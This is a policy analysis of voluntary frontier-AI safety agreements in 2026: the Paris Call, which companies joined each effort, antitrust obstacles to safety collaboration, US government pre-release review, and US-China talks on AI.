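On 9 November, President Macron of France hosted talks that led to another voluntary agreement, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Its text (Government of the Netherlands, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026) commits signatories to develop common methods for evaluating advanced models and to share warnings about serious incidents. Developers also promised to build ways to shut down models under their control, and to support independent testing where they consider it appropriate.

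Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reports that the call sets no shared limits on risk and that the United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign it. Stanciuc counts six states and ten companies as signatories, but the Dutch government's copy lists nine states, including Britain and Japan, and nine companies. The extra states may have joined later, since the call remains open to new signatories, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026).

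Most of the states that signed could suffer from an AI catastrophe but have little power to prevent one. The Netherlands, which has ASML, and Britain, which is home to Google DeepMind, are exceptions. But the two governments with the most power over leading developers did not sign. This unequal distribution of power limited what the agreement could achieve, however sincere its members were.

The table shows which large American companies took part in each of these efforts.

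| Company | Safety framework considers rivals' models | METR's exercise | Deadlines under the White House accord | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | No | No | No |
| Nvidia | Not identified | No | Yes | No |
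| SpaceX (xAI) | Not identified | No | Yes | No |

Anthropic and OpenAI, which compete very closely, were the only companies to take part in all three joint efforts. This is only weak evidence against Askell and colleagues' prediction that close competitors will find cooperation harder, because none of these efforts stops a company from releasing a better model before its rival does.

### Is antitrust law in the way?

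Developers who agreed to stop building a dangerous kind of model would be restricting output together, as a cartel does. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a US antitrust law, bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts automatically condemn some, such as price fixing, and weigh the benefits and harms of most others. Felstead thinks that many safety collaborations could survive a legal challenge, but that companies may not want to take the risk. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, for example, they used only models already released, possibly because they feared attention from regulators.

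US courts can award three times the harm that an illegal agreement caused, which can deter a company from joining a safety collaboration. Suppose a company values a collaboration at $20 million and sees a 10% chance that a court will find the collaboration caused $100 million of harm. The company's expected damages are $30 million if the court triples them and $10 million if it doesn't, so the collaboration is worthwhile only without tripling.

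A law on joint research already limits damages in this way, but not for agreements that restrict output. Felstead suggests that Congress could extend it to temporary pauses linked to specific dangers, or exempt companies that share safety information, as it did in 2015 for sharing information about cybersecurity threats. Regulators could also restore the guidelines on collaboration between competitors that they withdrew in 2024. Andrew Ferguson, who voted against withdrawing them, is now a vice chair of the White House's AI task force.

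Antitrust law hasn't prevented all cooperation. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, describes the Frontier Model Forum, through which Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI support independent safety research and share some information. Companies can also ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan in advance. Developers' fear of antitrust law and their wish to win may both help explain why they haven't agreed to pause.

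### Power from outside the group

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an order letting the government examine the most advanced models for up to a month before their release. Newsday (2026) reports that participation was voluntary for developers. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the release of a new model at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice.

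These events make the later promises harder to interpret, because a company that knows the government can take its best product off the market has a strong reason to accept an invitation to a White House lunch. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* adds that the administration was considering giving the accord legal force, so companies may have signed hoping to avoid or influence stricter rules. We can't tell whether the same six companies would have agreed without that pressure.

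An outside authority can stop companies from free-riding, as Texas did when it imposed quotas on oil producers, but it can also favour some companies over others. The rules for reviewing new models were confidential, and in September a coalition of advocacy groups wrote to Trump asking him to publish them (ARI, 2026). Without the rules, outsiders can't easily check whether the government treats competitors equally. The US government also has much less authority over Chinese developers than over American ones.

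### Washington and Beijing

If a small group were enough for cooperation, two governments should find it easier to cooperate than six companies. In September 2026, after a summit with China, the United States announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for discussing incidents, as Axios reported that month. Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details. China said in its account of the meeting that AI should always remain under human control.

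US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (2026), in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, reports that no written statement from the talks included this.

A channel for incidents could reduce strategic uncertainty if both governments use it honestly, but neither has publicly accepted a limit that the other could check. Rivalry may matter more than the number of players, since each side fears what the other would do with a lead.

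The gap between American and Chinese models creates another difficulty. If a Chinese open-weight model gains a dangerous ability six months after an American one, strict safeguards on the American model only delay misuse by six months. The American developer then has less reason to pay for them unless Chinese developers do the same. The public record doesn't show how much risk developers in either country take as the gap changes, so it can't settle whether Armstrong and colleagues or Stafford and colleagues are right about what happens when a laggard catches up.

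### How much can a few months show?

Promises are weak evidence when they are easy to make. Suppose 95% of companies that intend to keep the accord would sign it, but so would 80% of those that don't. If we initially think a company is equally likely to be either kind, its signature raises the chance that it intends to keep the accord only from 50% to 54%. If 80% of sincere companies would publish a critical audit but only 20% of the others would, publishing one would raise that chance from 50% to 80%.

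Most of this cooperation is also very new. The accord is about two months old, and its first deadline hasn't arrived. Players in public goods games often give generously in the first round but much less by the last, and many cartels survive for a year before they collapse. The accord will face a harder test when an auditor finds a serious problem in a model that a company wants to release before its rival's.
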